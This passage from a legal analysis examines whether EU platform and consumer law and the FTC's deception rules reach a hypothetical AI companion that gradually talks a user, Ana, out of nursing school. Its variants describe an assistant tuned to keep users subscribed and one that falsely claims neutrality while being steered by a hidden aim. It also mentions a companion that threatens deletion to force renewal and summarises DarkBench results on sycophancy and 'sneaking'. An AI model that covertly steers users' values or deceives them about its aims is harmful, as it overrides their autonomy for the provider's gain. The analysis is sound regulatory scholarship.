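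This wording fits conversation that changes a user's values better than the AI Act's ban on manipulation does. But Article 25 has three limits, each of which is a problem for Ana. It applies only to online platforms, only to their interfaces, and only to practices that neither consumer law nor the GDPR already covers.

### Whether an assistant is an online platform

The DSA regulates intermediary services, which mostly carry or store other people's information. Three of its definitions are relevant to assistants:

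- A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request. Cloud storage is an example.
- An online platform is a hosting service that also disseminates this information to the public at the user's request, as a social network does.
- An online search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the full definition.

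*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that an assistant can be a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse describe ChatGPT as a hybrid that works as a search engine because it can search the live web. They also consider it a hosting service because it stores what users type, which users implicitly ask for when they expect to continue an earlier conversation. They argue that it has some features of a platform because paying users can build customised versions, called custom GPTs, and publish them for any registered user to find.

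Philipp Hacker and colleagues take the opposite view in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They argue that a host stores what its users provide, whereas the text in a chatbot's reply comes from the model. They rely on a judgment about eBay in which the Court of Justice held that a company can lose a host's legal protection if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its users' offers. A company whose model writes the text interferes far more than one that promotes offers.

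The two sides disagree more about ChatGPT as a whole than about Ana's case. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's replies are not hosted content. They also accept that users' prompts do not currently meet the test for a platform, which requires dissemination to the public, meaning that information is made available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Only Ana can read her conversations, so even if her assistant hosts them, it does not disseminate them, and on its own it is probably not an online platform.

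On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, its first classification of a major assistant. The "very large" category covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and the additional duties apply four months after the company is notified, by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both converses and searches the web. OpenAI did not contest this description, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). Two days after the announcement, the legal scholar Tobias Mast noted that the decision itself was still unpublished. He considers the classification defensible and expects other chatbots with search functions to follow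 once they have enough users (Mast, 2026, *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*).

The label matters because Article 25 binds platforms but not search engines. Its designation as a search engine therefore brings ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest duties but leaves its conversations outside the ban on dark patterns. One explanation for the choice is that platform law shields companies from liability for content that their users upload. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling a chatbot a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's content.

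The Commission might treat an assistant differently if it were part of a social network. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if the assistant had been built into social media, as Grok is. X, which offers Grok, is clearly a provider of an online platform, and Article 25 refers to such a provider's "online interfaces" in general.

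| Kind of assistant | Article 25 (dark patterns) | Articles 34 and 35 (risk duties) |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat app with no web search | No | No |
| Chat app where users publish their own characters | Yes for the public part; doubtful for private chats | Only if the public part has 45 million EU users |
| ChatGPT | Not as a search engine; arguably for custom GPTs | Yes for search, by January 2027; disputed for chat |
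| Assistant built into a very large social network | Probably | Yes |

Ana's assistant, as described so far, belongs in the first row. A companion app with two million users could belong there too, no matter how many hours each user spends talking to it. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close much of this gap, because its Article 10 would apply similar wording to all traders.

### Whether the conversation is part of the interface

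If Ana's assistant is part of a social network, Article 25 applies to its provider, but she would still have to show that the conversation is part of how the provider designs, organises or operates its interface.

On a narrow reading, the interface is what surrounds the conversation, such as buttons, menus, default settings and pop-ups. Recital 67 supports this reading by referring to the "structure, design or functionalities" of an interface. So does Article 25(3), which names three practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines: giving some choices more prominence when asking the user to decide, repeatedly asking for a choice that the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Under this reading, a regulator could examine whether Ana's app hides the cancel button or sends her a notification every evening at nine, but not what the assistant tells her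 about night shifts.

A broader reading of Article 25 would cover a chatbot's replies. A chat app consists mainly of a text box and replies, so the replies are how the service operates. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, which is wide enough to include the model that writes the replies. The word "operate" would also add little if Article 25 were only about screen layout. The Commission has shown some sympathy for a broad approach, suggesting in a 2025 report on how the DSA fits with other laws that the verbs "design", "organise" and "operate" could cover dynamic dark patterns, which are difficult to address under consumer law.

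The provider's own model writes a chatbot's replies, which distinguishes them from misleading posts on a social network. Those posts also appear on the network's interface, but other users write them, and nobody treats them as dark patterns by the network. The worry about free expression is harder to answer, because if every reply is part of the interface, a regulator could review the wording of any conversation on any subject. Recital 67 also states that the rules should not stop providers from interacting directly with their users, though it was written with offers of new services in mind.

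A court could take a middle course and treat a reply as part of the interface when it serves the same function as a button or pop-up. If Ana typed that she wanted to cancel her subscription and the assistant asked her four times to reconsider, this would have the same effect as four pop-ups. The guilt-inducing messages that some companion apps send when people say goodbye would also qualify. This approach is probably the most likely outcome because it closely follows the examples in the DSA and doesn't require anyone to police ordinary talk. But it would leave out nearly everything that changed Ana's aims, such as a remark about student debt, which doesn't function as a button or pop-up.

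If a court accepted the broad reading, the rest of Article 25(1) would be fairly easy to apply. The article refers to "decisions" without limiting them to purchases or settings, so letting the nursing school's deadline pass could count. The slant in the assistant's answers resembles giving some choices more prominence, although the assistant never asks Ana to choose. The hidden-aim variant would again be the simplest, because the assistant falsely claims to be neutral. The DSA does not specify whether courts should consider the effect on an average user or on someone like Ana. If a court considered only the average user, Ana's depression would do little to strengthen the vulnerable-user variant.

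Research on dark patterns in chatbots offers only limited help with the basic case. Esben Kran and colleagues' *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts written to bring out six kinds of behaviour, and used other models to judge the replies. The six categories were:

- favouring the products of the model's own developer
- encouraging the user to feel that the chatbot is a friend
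- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's beliefs to please them
- claiming human traits such as feelings
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the model to rewrite or summarise

On average, 48% of the replies contained the behaviour that the prompt tested for, with 79% for sneaking and 13% for sycophancy. The models are now old, but the categories still show what researchers mean by a "dark pattern" in conversation.

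None of the categories describes a change in values. Sycophancy reinforces what people already believe, while Ana's assistant gradually talked her out of something she wanted. Encouraging friendship might explain why she came back every night, but not which way the assistant pushed her. Sneaking is the closest, since the model changes the user's meaning, but it does so in a piece of text, where the user can compare the two versions. The study also tested short exchanges, which would not reveal a slant that builds up over 240 evenings. A regulator who relied on this research could identify several bad behaviors in an assistant and still miss how it changed Ana's mind about nursing school.

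### What consumer law and the GDPR leave over

Article 25(2) exempts practices "covered by" the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) or the GDPR from the ban. The DSA does not define when a practice is covered, and lawyers disagree about it.

On one interpretation, the UCPD covers every commercial practice aimed at consumers, whether or not the practice is unfair. An interface that a company offers to paying customers would normally be a commercial practice, so Article 25 would give consumers almost no protection. It would mainly protect people who use a platform for their work. A shopkeeper selling through an online marketplace could rely on Article 25 against a manipulative design, but Ana, using an assistant at home, could not. This would be a strange result for a law that aims to protect consumers.

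The other interpretation is that the UCPD covers only the practices it prohibits, so a practice that consumer law permits could still breach Article 25. This gives Article 25 a wider scope and fits the UCPD's description of its scope, which refers to *unfair* commercial practices. However, the UCPD already has a broad general clause, so it is hard to find a manipulative practice that the UCPD permits and the DSA forbids.

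Value-shifting conversation may be one of the few practices that Article 25 covers. The UCPD protects decisions about products, and Ana's decision about nursing school is not obviously one of them. If a court held that her case fell outside the UCPD for this reason, Article 25 could apply on the gap-filling interpretation. It could not apply on the stricter interpretation, because a nightly conversation that a company supplies for €20 a month is probably a commercial practice, whatever it is about. Ana could then lose under the UCPD because her decision was not about a product, and under the DSA because the UCPD covered the practice.

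The exclusion for practices covered by the GDPR causes a similar problem. Ana's assistant uses what it remembers about her, so it processes personal data every time it replies. If that meant the GDPR covered the conversation, Article 25 would apply to hardly any personalised service. A more reasonable reading would exclude only practices that concern the data itself, such as a misleading consent form.

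The Commission's practice suggests that it does not consider Article 25(2) a serious obstacle. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA. One of the breaches was the blue checkmark, which implied that X had verified an account although anyone could buy it. Many of the people it misled were consumers, but the decision did not discuss the overlap with the UCPD. A court reviewing a future decision might consider that overlap a more serious obstacle. The case also differs from eight months of accurate remarks because it involved a visible symbol that meant something false.

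### The duty to assess risks to mental well-being

Very large platforms and search engines have a second set of duties that apply even if no dark pattern is found. Article 34 requires them to identify and assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks can come from the design or functioning of the service and its related systems, or from how people use it. They include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and negative effects on minors, public health and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires the companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks.

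These duties are broader than Article 25. Under the recitals to the DSA, in the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, companies should consider all algorithmic systems that may be relevant, as well as information that is legal but contributes to a risk. Nobody would have to decide whether the assistant's replies are part of an interface. The provider of Ana's assistant could have to examine it even if everything it said were true.

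The main dispute over ChatGPT is whether the duties cover conversations in which it does not search the web. Politico's reporting, which Stan summarises, suggests that they largely do not. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not when they discuss whom to vote for. The same would be true of a conversation about whether to go back to nursing school. According to MLex, members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps.

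The duties arguably extend to conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the chat function could be a "related system" under Article 34. The European Commission also says the designation gives it power to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable, any related system". Search and chat are hard to separate in practice, because ChatGPT can switch to search automatically and a single conversation can include both kinds of answer. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. They also note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base, so limiting the duties to search would leave out much of what people do with it.

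The Digital Services Act applies more clearly to an assistant built into a very large social network. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The main concern was sexualised fake images, but the Commission also referred to serious consequences for people's well-being. The investigation suggests that the Commission regards a built-in assistant as part of the service that the platform has to assess.

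Even where the duties apply, Ana's case is not an obvious example of the risk. The recitals mention interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, which fits the retention variant if the tuning makes it hard for her to stop. In the basic case she sleeps well and says she is happier, so a company could reasonably doubt that her mental well-being has suffered, let alone seriously. It might be easier to treat the loss of her aims as a risk to fundamental rights, because something can negatively affect the exercise of a person's rights without making them feel worse. Article 34 mentions human dignity and private life in particular, but does not exclude other rights, such as freedom of thought.

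The risk must also be systemic, so an effect on one user is not enough, but a rare effect can become systemic when a service has many users. If an assistant with 45 million users led one in a thousand to drop a long-held aim they would otherwise have kept, it would affect 45,000 people.

A serious risk assessment for an assistant like Ana's might start with long simulated conversations. The company could create test users who each mention an aim, have the assistant talk to them over several simulated months, and measure whether its answers consistently favour giving up that aim. Under the recitals, companies should also test their assumptions with the groups most affected, using methods such as surveys and focus groups. For Ana's assistant, this could mean asking consenting users what they want from their lives when they join and again every few months, and comparing users of different versions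 of the model. Mast says of chatbots in general that developers' laboratory experiments are useful, but that actual use in the EU also needs attention. He suggests that the AI Act could cover risks from the model while the DSA covers the service as people use it.

If the company found a slant, Article 35 would require it to take proportionate steps to reduce it. It could change the training so that user approval counts for less, or have the assistant mention reasons for an aim as well as against it. It could also let users see and edit what the assistant remembers. Very large services that use recommender systems must already offer an option that does not rely on profiling, and Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory across sessions should count as profiling. An option to turn memory off might therefore satisfy that duty, although the chatbot would still adapt to whatever a user revealed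 within one session. Turning memory off would only partly help Ana. The assistant could not build on her doubts from earlier sessions, but if the slant came from training, the assistant would still bring up night shifts whenever she mentioned the forms.

Articles 34 and 35 would leave the company a good deal of discretion, as the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does, although the articles are binding. Under the recitals, companies should avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of their service and give particular consideration to freedom of expression. A provider could fairly argue that an assistant trained to encourage ambition would also be steering people. The measure least open to this objection is probably to ask users what they are aiming for and tell them when the conversation has drifted from it, which would let Ana decide whether she minded.

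## Commercial practices and transactional decisions in EU consumer law

EU consumer law binds every company that deals with consumers, so it covers small companion apps as well as very large platforms. Its main instrument is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which applies through member states' national laws. Courts and authorities can order a company to stop an unfair practice without proof that anyone suffered a loss or that the company acted intentionally or carelessly. Ana's contentment is therefore a much smaller obstacle than under the AI Act. But the directive protects consumers' economic interests, which may not include the career plan and the chance to make peace with her sister that Ana gave up.

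### What makes a commercial practice unfair

The directive applies when a trader deals with a consumer, meaning someone acting outside their trade or profession. The company that charges Ana €20 a month is a trader, and she is a consumer. The trader's conduct must also be a commercial practice, which means any act, omission, course of conduct or communication "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". The European Union's consolidated text of September 2026 explicitly includes digital services as products, so the assistant is a product.

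Under the general clause in Article 5, a commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour with regard to the product. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field. Material distortion means much the same as in the AI Act, except that the resulting decision must be a transactional one.

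There is no settled view of what professional diligence requires of a company whose product talks to people about their lives. A regulator could look at codes of conduct and what careful competitors do, such as testing for one-sided advice before release.

The directive also describes two common kinds of unfair practice, misleading and aggressive. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the Court of Justice held that an authority that has shown a practice to be misleading need not also prove a lack of professional diligence.

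A misleading action contains false information or deceives the average consumer in some other way, "even if the information is factually correct". The deception must concern one of the listed subjects, which include the product's benefits and risks, the results to expect from its use, and the motives for the practice. The basic Ana case fits this poorly because the assistant's one-sided remarks are about nursing, not the assistant.

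A misleading omission leaves out or obscures information that the average consumer needs for an informed transactional decision. This ground is more promising for Ana. If the company knows that its assistant tends to talk users out of their plans, that tendency is arguably a product risk that many people would want to know about before subscribing. In the drift variant, the company may not know about the tendency. An authority could reply that a diligent company would have found out, but it is awkward to accuse a company of omitting information that nobody had.

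Aggressive practices significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a case about couriers who waited while customers signed phone contracts, the Court described undue influence as the "forced conditioning of the consumer's will". An assistant that knows about Ana's quarrel with her sister and her bad evenings has some power over her, but calm remarks about student debt do not force her to do anything. An authority would have a better case if the assistant answered her attempts to cancel with repeated appeals to her loneliness, because the factors it must consider include persistence, exploiting a misfortune that the trader knows about, and obstacles to ending a contract.

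Annex I of the directive lists practices that are always unfair, so authorities need not assess their effect on consumers. EUbusiness gives bait advertising and some "today only" offers as examples, and the European Audiovisual Observatory cites falsely telling people that they have won a prize. The list also bans telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they do not buy. An AI companion that told a user it would be deleted unless she renewed her subscription would come close to this, but nothing on the list concerns advice about how to live.

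### The transactional decision

Apart from blacklisted practices, a commercial practice is unfair only if it affects, or is likely to affect, a consumer's transactional decision. The directive defines this as any decision about "whether, how and on what terms" to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it. The definition includes decisions not to act.

The Court of Justice interpreted this definition broadly in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013). A leaflet from an Italian supermarket group advertised a laptop at a reduced price. A customer went to the shop in Trento during the promotion and found the laptop unavailable. The Court held that the decision to enter the shop was a transactional decision because it was directly related to the decision whether to buy.

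Under the same judgment, a practice is misleading only if it is also likely to cause a consumer to make a transactional decision they would not have made otherwise, according to Local Government Lawyer, a British legal publication. A false statement that could not affect anybody's decision about a product is therefore not enough.

In December 2021, the European Commission adopted new guidance on the directive that takes the idea of a transactional decision further. According to *European Commission issues updated guidance*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission considers any consumer decision concerning a purchase to be transactional. The examples include clicking on a link, staying with a provider instead of switching, and continuing to use a service by browsing or scrolling.

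The last example, scrolling through a free feed, is much less closely tied to a purchase than entering the shop in Trento, because the person scrolling may never buy anything. The Commission includes it because many companies earn money from their users' attention. This reasoning makes economic sense, but the guidance does not bind the Court, which could require a closer link to a purchase.

### Cognitive bias and the average consumer

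In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court considered how rational the average consumer is. An Italian lender had offered customers seeking a personal loan an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. The Italian competition authority regarded this as aggressive, since customers might think they had to buy the policy to get the loan. It wanted the lender to leave seven days between the signing of the two contracts. An Italian court then asked the Court whether the average consumer is the perfectly rational person of economic theory or someone whose rationality is limited.

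The Court accepted that biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions, but it required authorities to show that a bias was likely to distort behaviour in the particular case. It also held that offering a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together is not always aggressive. An authority that finds the practice unfair may require a reasonable cooling-off period, unless a less restrictive measure would work.

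This helps Ana to some extent, because a regulator could argue that the repeated remarks about night shifts would bias anyone, without presenting her as unusually weak. The Commission's 2021 guidance goes further, accepting that an authority may consider a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person it was aimed at. However, *Compass Banca* was about people deciding whether to buy insurance, and a bias that affects only Ana's view of nursing does not distort a transactional decision.

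### Whether advice about how to live is a commercial practice

The company is supplying its product when Ana mentions the application forms and the assistant responds by talking about debt. The directive covers practices before, during and after a transaction. In *Gelvora* (2017), a case about debt collection, the Court confirmed that this includes what a trader does while a contract is being carried out. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court held that a Hungarian cable company had engaged in a misleading commercial practice by giving one subscriber a single wrong answer about when his contract ended, even though it had not meant to deceive him. A lawyer could argue that the assistant's replies are directly connected with supplying a service, and that 240 evenings of them are a course of conduct.

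But the cable company's answer was about the contract, while Ana's assistant talks about nursing. That conversation is the service itself, not a way of selling it. If every feature of a service were a commercial practice, the directive might cover a novel that persuaded its readers not to marry. Recital 7 limits the directive to practices "directly related to influencing consumers' transactional decisions" and excludes those that mainly serve other purposes. The Court drew a similar distinction in *Kirschstein* (2019), about a Belgian rule on who may award master's degrees. It held that the rule did not regulate a commercial practice, because it determined who could provide a service and not how they promoted or sold it.

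The purpose of the conversation could therefore matter a great deal, even though the directive does not require an intention to mislead. In the retention variant, the company tuned the assistant to affect whether users keep subscribing, so the replies are a sales technique as well as a service. In the drift variant, a court could more easily regard the slant as a defect in the quality of the advice. Ana's complaint would then fall under contract law, which the directive does not affect. Her case there would also be weak, since a company that promised helpful and pleasant conversation could argue that it had kept its promise.

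### The subscription and the nightly conversations

Ana made several kinds of decision during the eight months, and the law treats them differently.

| Ana's decision | Transactional under the current directive? | Transactional under the proposed Digital Fairness Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribing in the first month | Yes | Yes |
| Letting the subscription renew | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing to use the app each night | Yes, in the Commission's view | Yes, expressly |
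| Letting the nursing school's deadline pass | Probably not | Probably not |
| Not calling her sister | No | No |

A private nursing school that charges fees sells a service, so Ana's decision not to enrol could be a decision not to buy a product. But her case would then depend on whether her school charged fees. Even if it did, the general clause refers to economic behaviour "with regard to the product", which most naturally means the product that the trader promotes or supplies.

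Ana's seven renewals easily fit the definition of a transactional decision, because letting a subscription continue is a decision to keep a product and pay for it. It is harder to show that the slant in the assistant's answers caused her to renew. She seems to have kept paying because she enjoyed the conversations, and she might have enjoyed an equally friendly assistant without the slant just as much.

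Suppose that after eight months, 850 of every 1,000 subscribers to an even-handed version are still paying, compared with 900 of every 1,000 for the slanted one. The slant has kept about 50 people, but most subscribers would have stayed anyway, so the company could argue that the average consumer's decision was the same with either version. A court would not have to accept this, because the average consumer test "is not a statistical test" (recital 18). It would use its own judgement about how a typical subscriber reacts, with these figures as evidence.

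The retention variant most clearly links changed values to a transaction. If the model learned that users with fewer plans keep their subscriptions longer, making Ana's plans fade is a way to get her to renew. The directive could apply to the change in her values because it was a means of selling. The drift variant might have the same effect on renewals, and a lack of intent would be no defence. But the company's files would contain no sales target or tuning decision, so a regulator would have to rely on measuring the effect.

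If the Commission is right that continued use counts as a transactional decision, Ana made about 240 such decisions instead of eight. But the nightly conversations raise the same problem as under the AI Act, since she may simply have wanted to talk.

An argument based on omitted information works better for Ana's early decisions than for her later ones. In the first month, she would probably have refused an assistant if she had known it would discourage her from nursing. By the eighth month, the same warning might not bother her, because she no longer wants to be a nurse. A company that changes its customers' aims can therefore make its own omission seem less important to them. A regulator could partly avoid this problem by asking what a typical new subscriber would want to know.

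The hidden-aim variant is much simpler. By falsely claiming to be neutral, the assistant misleads Ana about a main characteristic of the service, and the average subscriber would probably cancel on learning that someone had instructed the assistant to steer them. An authority could win this case without deciding whether Ana's new aims are worse than her old ones, because the claim is a lie about a product, like selling ordinary coffee as decaffeinated.

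Article 11a of the current directive gives consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. Ana might recover some of her €160, but compensation for the career would be much harder to get, because a national court would have to find that she had suffered a loss and that the practice caused it.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

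The Digital Fairness Act would keep most of the directive's substance. The European Commission says in the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, COM(2026) 1100, that the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist all carry over. It justifies the proposal by arguing that digital technologies let unfair practices affect consumers at scale and increase the risks "to their mental and physical wellbeing" as well as to their economic interests.

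Article 3(3) would make it law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues consider this one of the proposal's useful clarifications. Ana would mainly gain certainty, because a company could no longer argue that a court should ignore the 2021 guidance. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, also welcomes the change. She points out in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that companies increasingly profit from keeping people engaged even when nobody buys anything.

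Article 10(1), on deceptive and manipulative interfaces, would apply to every trader with an online interface. Unlike Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, it has no exception for practices that consumer law already covers. It would therefore cover Ana's private chat app, although a court would still have to decide whether the assistant's replies are part of the interface.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 5(4)(c) of the proposal connects the new chapter on digital fairness to the general clause, so that a breach of Article 10 or any other rule in the chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice. A regulator that proved manipulation under Article 10 might then not have to prove separately that the practice distorted a transactional decision.

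A new part of the blacklist would prohibit ten deceptive designs in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. She accepts that existing law often forbids these designs, but says they spread anyway because regulators had to show unfairness through complex legal assessments. The new entries might help Ana if the assistant kept asking her to reconsider a cancellation, but they would not help with its remarks about night shifts.

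The Commission could add or change entries in this new part through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU treaties allow delegated acts only for "non-essential" parts of a law, and disputes are likely over whether adding outright bans meets that condition, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The objection would probably be stronger against a ban on steering users' life goals than against a ban on another kind of misleading button.

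The Commission's proposed new powers to investigate and fine companies would cover only "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current rules on cooperation between consumer authorities, these are infringements likely to harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, together accounting for at least two thirds of the EU's population. Ana's complaint alone would not qualify, but a slanted assistant sold across the EU might. Non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU, according to Xinhua.

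Sibony and colleagues see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope and coherence. They call the title a misnomer, because the law would also govern offline commercial practices, and suggest "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" instead. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design and test, most clearly in its separate rules on addictive design. She also wants lawmakers to clarify how Article 10 relates to the Digital Services Act, because the two laws overlap and different authorities may enforce them.

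### AI agents that make contracts

The proposal's special rules for AI agents concern software that buys things for people. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can act and take decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by the law firm William Fry, consumers first using such a system would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. They could change this choice at any time.

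If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, Article 26(4)(b) would require the agent to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. William Fry compares this requirement to a duty of loyalty, under which an agent must prioritize the interests of the person it acts for.

Ana's assistant only talks to her, so these rules would not apply. If it could also book courses, and a yoga studio paid the company a commission, the assistant would have to tell her about the commission before enrolling her in a €30 class. The company also benefits if she stays at home and talks to the assistant, but Article 26 of the proposal would not require it to disclose that interest when the assistant advises her against nursing school.

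### Whether the proposal covers a change of values

The proposal clearly covers Ana's use of the assistant, but it covers the change in her values only if a court reads Article 10 broadly. The argument for a broad reading is that the article forbids interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" without limiting what the manipulation must be about. Only its final words, on material distortion, refer to economic behaviour. On this reading, an assistant that manipulates Ana into giving up an aim breaks the rule even if she would have renewed her subscription anyway.

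The word "otherwise" weakens this reading, because a ban on deceiving, manipulating or "otherwise" distorting economic behaviour suggests that deception and manipulation are themselves ways of distorting it. The explanatory memorandum also supports the narrower reading. The Commission writes there that the new rules apply "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C commercial practices", meaning practices between businesses and consumers. The rules would then cover advice about nursing only if it counts as a commercial practice, which is uncertain.

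The Commission's economic estimates also focus on use. It expects its proposals to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, a figure that Domínguez de Olazábal says includes the value of lost time. Ana's 240 evenings could in principle count towards that total, but the aims she lost would not, except perhaps for some future earnings. An assistant that discouraged her just as effectively in five minutes a night would therefore hardly affect the figure.

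Two groups had asked for a law with wider scope. Albert, Sax and Helberger's policy brief for the DSA Observatory (2026) proposed a new category of "digital commercial practices" covering all the influences, designs and interactions people meet online. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), asked for the directive to apply to all unfair commercial practices, whatever type of harm they cause. The new category would probably be more useful for Ana, because it would deal with the doubt about whether the assistant's advice is a commercial practice. BEUC's change would leave that doubt, although her loss would no longer have to be economic.

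Under either change, consumer authorities used to judging whether advertisements mislead people about prices would also have to judge conversations about work and family. Parliament and Council could limit this work by requiring a company to disclose any consistent slant it finds in its assistant's advice. Ana could then decide, while she still wanted to be a nurse, whether to keep talking to the assistant.

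## Deception, unfairness and abuse in United States law

Federal consumer law in the United States has no separate ban on manipulation. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and unfairness and deception have separate tests. A practice can be unfair, deceptive or both, as the Federal Reserve explains to bank examiners. If Ana lived in Ohio, the FTC could use either test against the company that sells her the assistant.

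### Deception

The FTC (2016), restating a test from 1983, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide about a product. An omission can be as deceptive as a false statement. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's briefing *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), implied claims and half-truths also count, and misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough. The company's motive is irrelevant, and the FTC doesn't have to weigh consumers' injuries against the benefits they receive.

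The hidden-aim variant easily meets this test, because many people would choose another assistant if they knew the claim of neutrality was false. Ana's rating of 8 out of 10 would not be a defence.

The basic case is much harder, because the FTC normally brings deception cases over what a company says about something it sells or promotes, and this company has no connection to nursing courses. A lawyer could still argue that the remarks about night shifts are half-truths about a service, since nursing schools sell training.

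In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that would treat some undisclosed steering of AI systems as deception, even if the company told no explicit lie. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version. The FTC reasons that AI companies promise, openly or through their marketing, that their systems will try to give the best answer, and that a company breaks this promise if it secretly steers its system towards another goal. The promise is material because people rely on it when they choose a system, and a developer's "hidden agenda" could leave them with worse answers than they paid for, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026).

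The proposal is mainly about politics. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) referred to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and criticised a Colorado law on AI discrimination. But its reasoning also applies to other hidden goals, and Spencer Fane notes that the FTC treats a profit motive like political pressure. This could support a claim against the company in the retention variant, since someone who asks for advice about nursing school does not expect the answer to depend on what keeps her subscribed. The company could reply that everybody knows businesses want to keep their customers. The FTC also accepts that AI systems legitimately balance several goals.

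The drift variant fits the proposal poorly. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC distinguishes intentional steering from errors caused by the technology's limits. A slant that comes from training on user approval falls somewhere between the two, because the company chose the training method but not its effect on users' aims. If its staff later discovered the slant and said nothing, the company would have a harder time calling the slant a technical limit.

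Under the proposal, a company could keep steering users if it told them it was doing so. The disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026). An assistant that steered users toward an easy life would therefore be lawful under this test if the company disclosed the steering in this way, even if many users dropped their plans.

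Several commentators doubt that the proposal would change much or survive a challenge. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding tool the FTC has and points out that all but one of the examples are hypothetical. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that reading an implied promise into AI marketing departs from the 1983 test. He approves of the distinction between deliberate steering and technical error and wants the FTC to expand it. That expansion would probably help the company in the drift variant.

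### What the company says about its assistant

A company's own advertising can make it liable even if the steering would otherwise be lawful. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service based on "Active Listening". In January 2025, it issued an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI "robot lawyer". In both cases, the FTC compared what the companies promised with what they sold, and did not have to show that the software had influenced anyone's thinking.

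The same method would work for Ana's assistant, depending on what the company had claimed. The slogans in the table are invented.

| Claim | When it could be deceptive |
|---|---|
| "Neutral advice, no agenda" | In the hidden-aim variant, and possibly the retention variant |
| "Built for your well-being, not your screen time" | In the retention variant |
| "Helps you reach your goals" | In any variant, if the company has no good evidence |
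| "Proven to improve mental health" | In any variant, if the research is missing or weak |
| "A friend for every evening" | Probably never, because it is too vague to test |

Advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and the FTC expects scientific evidence for claims about health. Ana's higher rating would not be enough evidence. This rule is the FTC's best argument in the drift variant. A company that advertised help with users' goals without ever checking whether users reached them could be liable even if it did not know about the slant.

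However, the company could settle such a case by dropping the slogan and leaving the assistant unchanged. A competitor that had promised only pleasant conversation would have no such claim to withdraw.

### Unfairness

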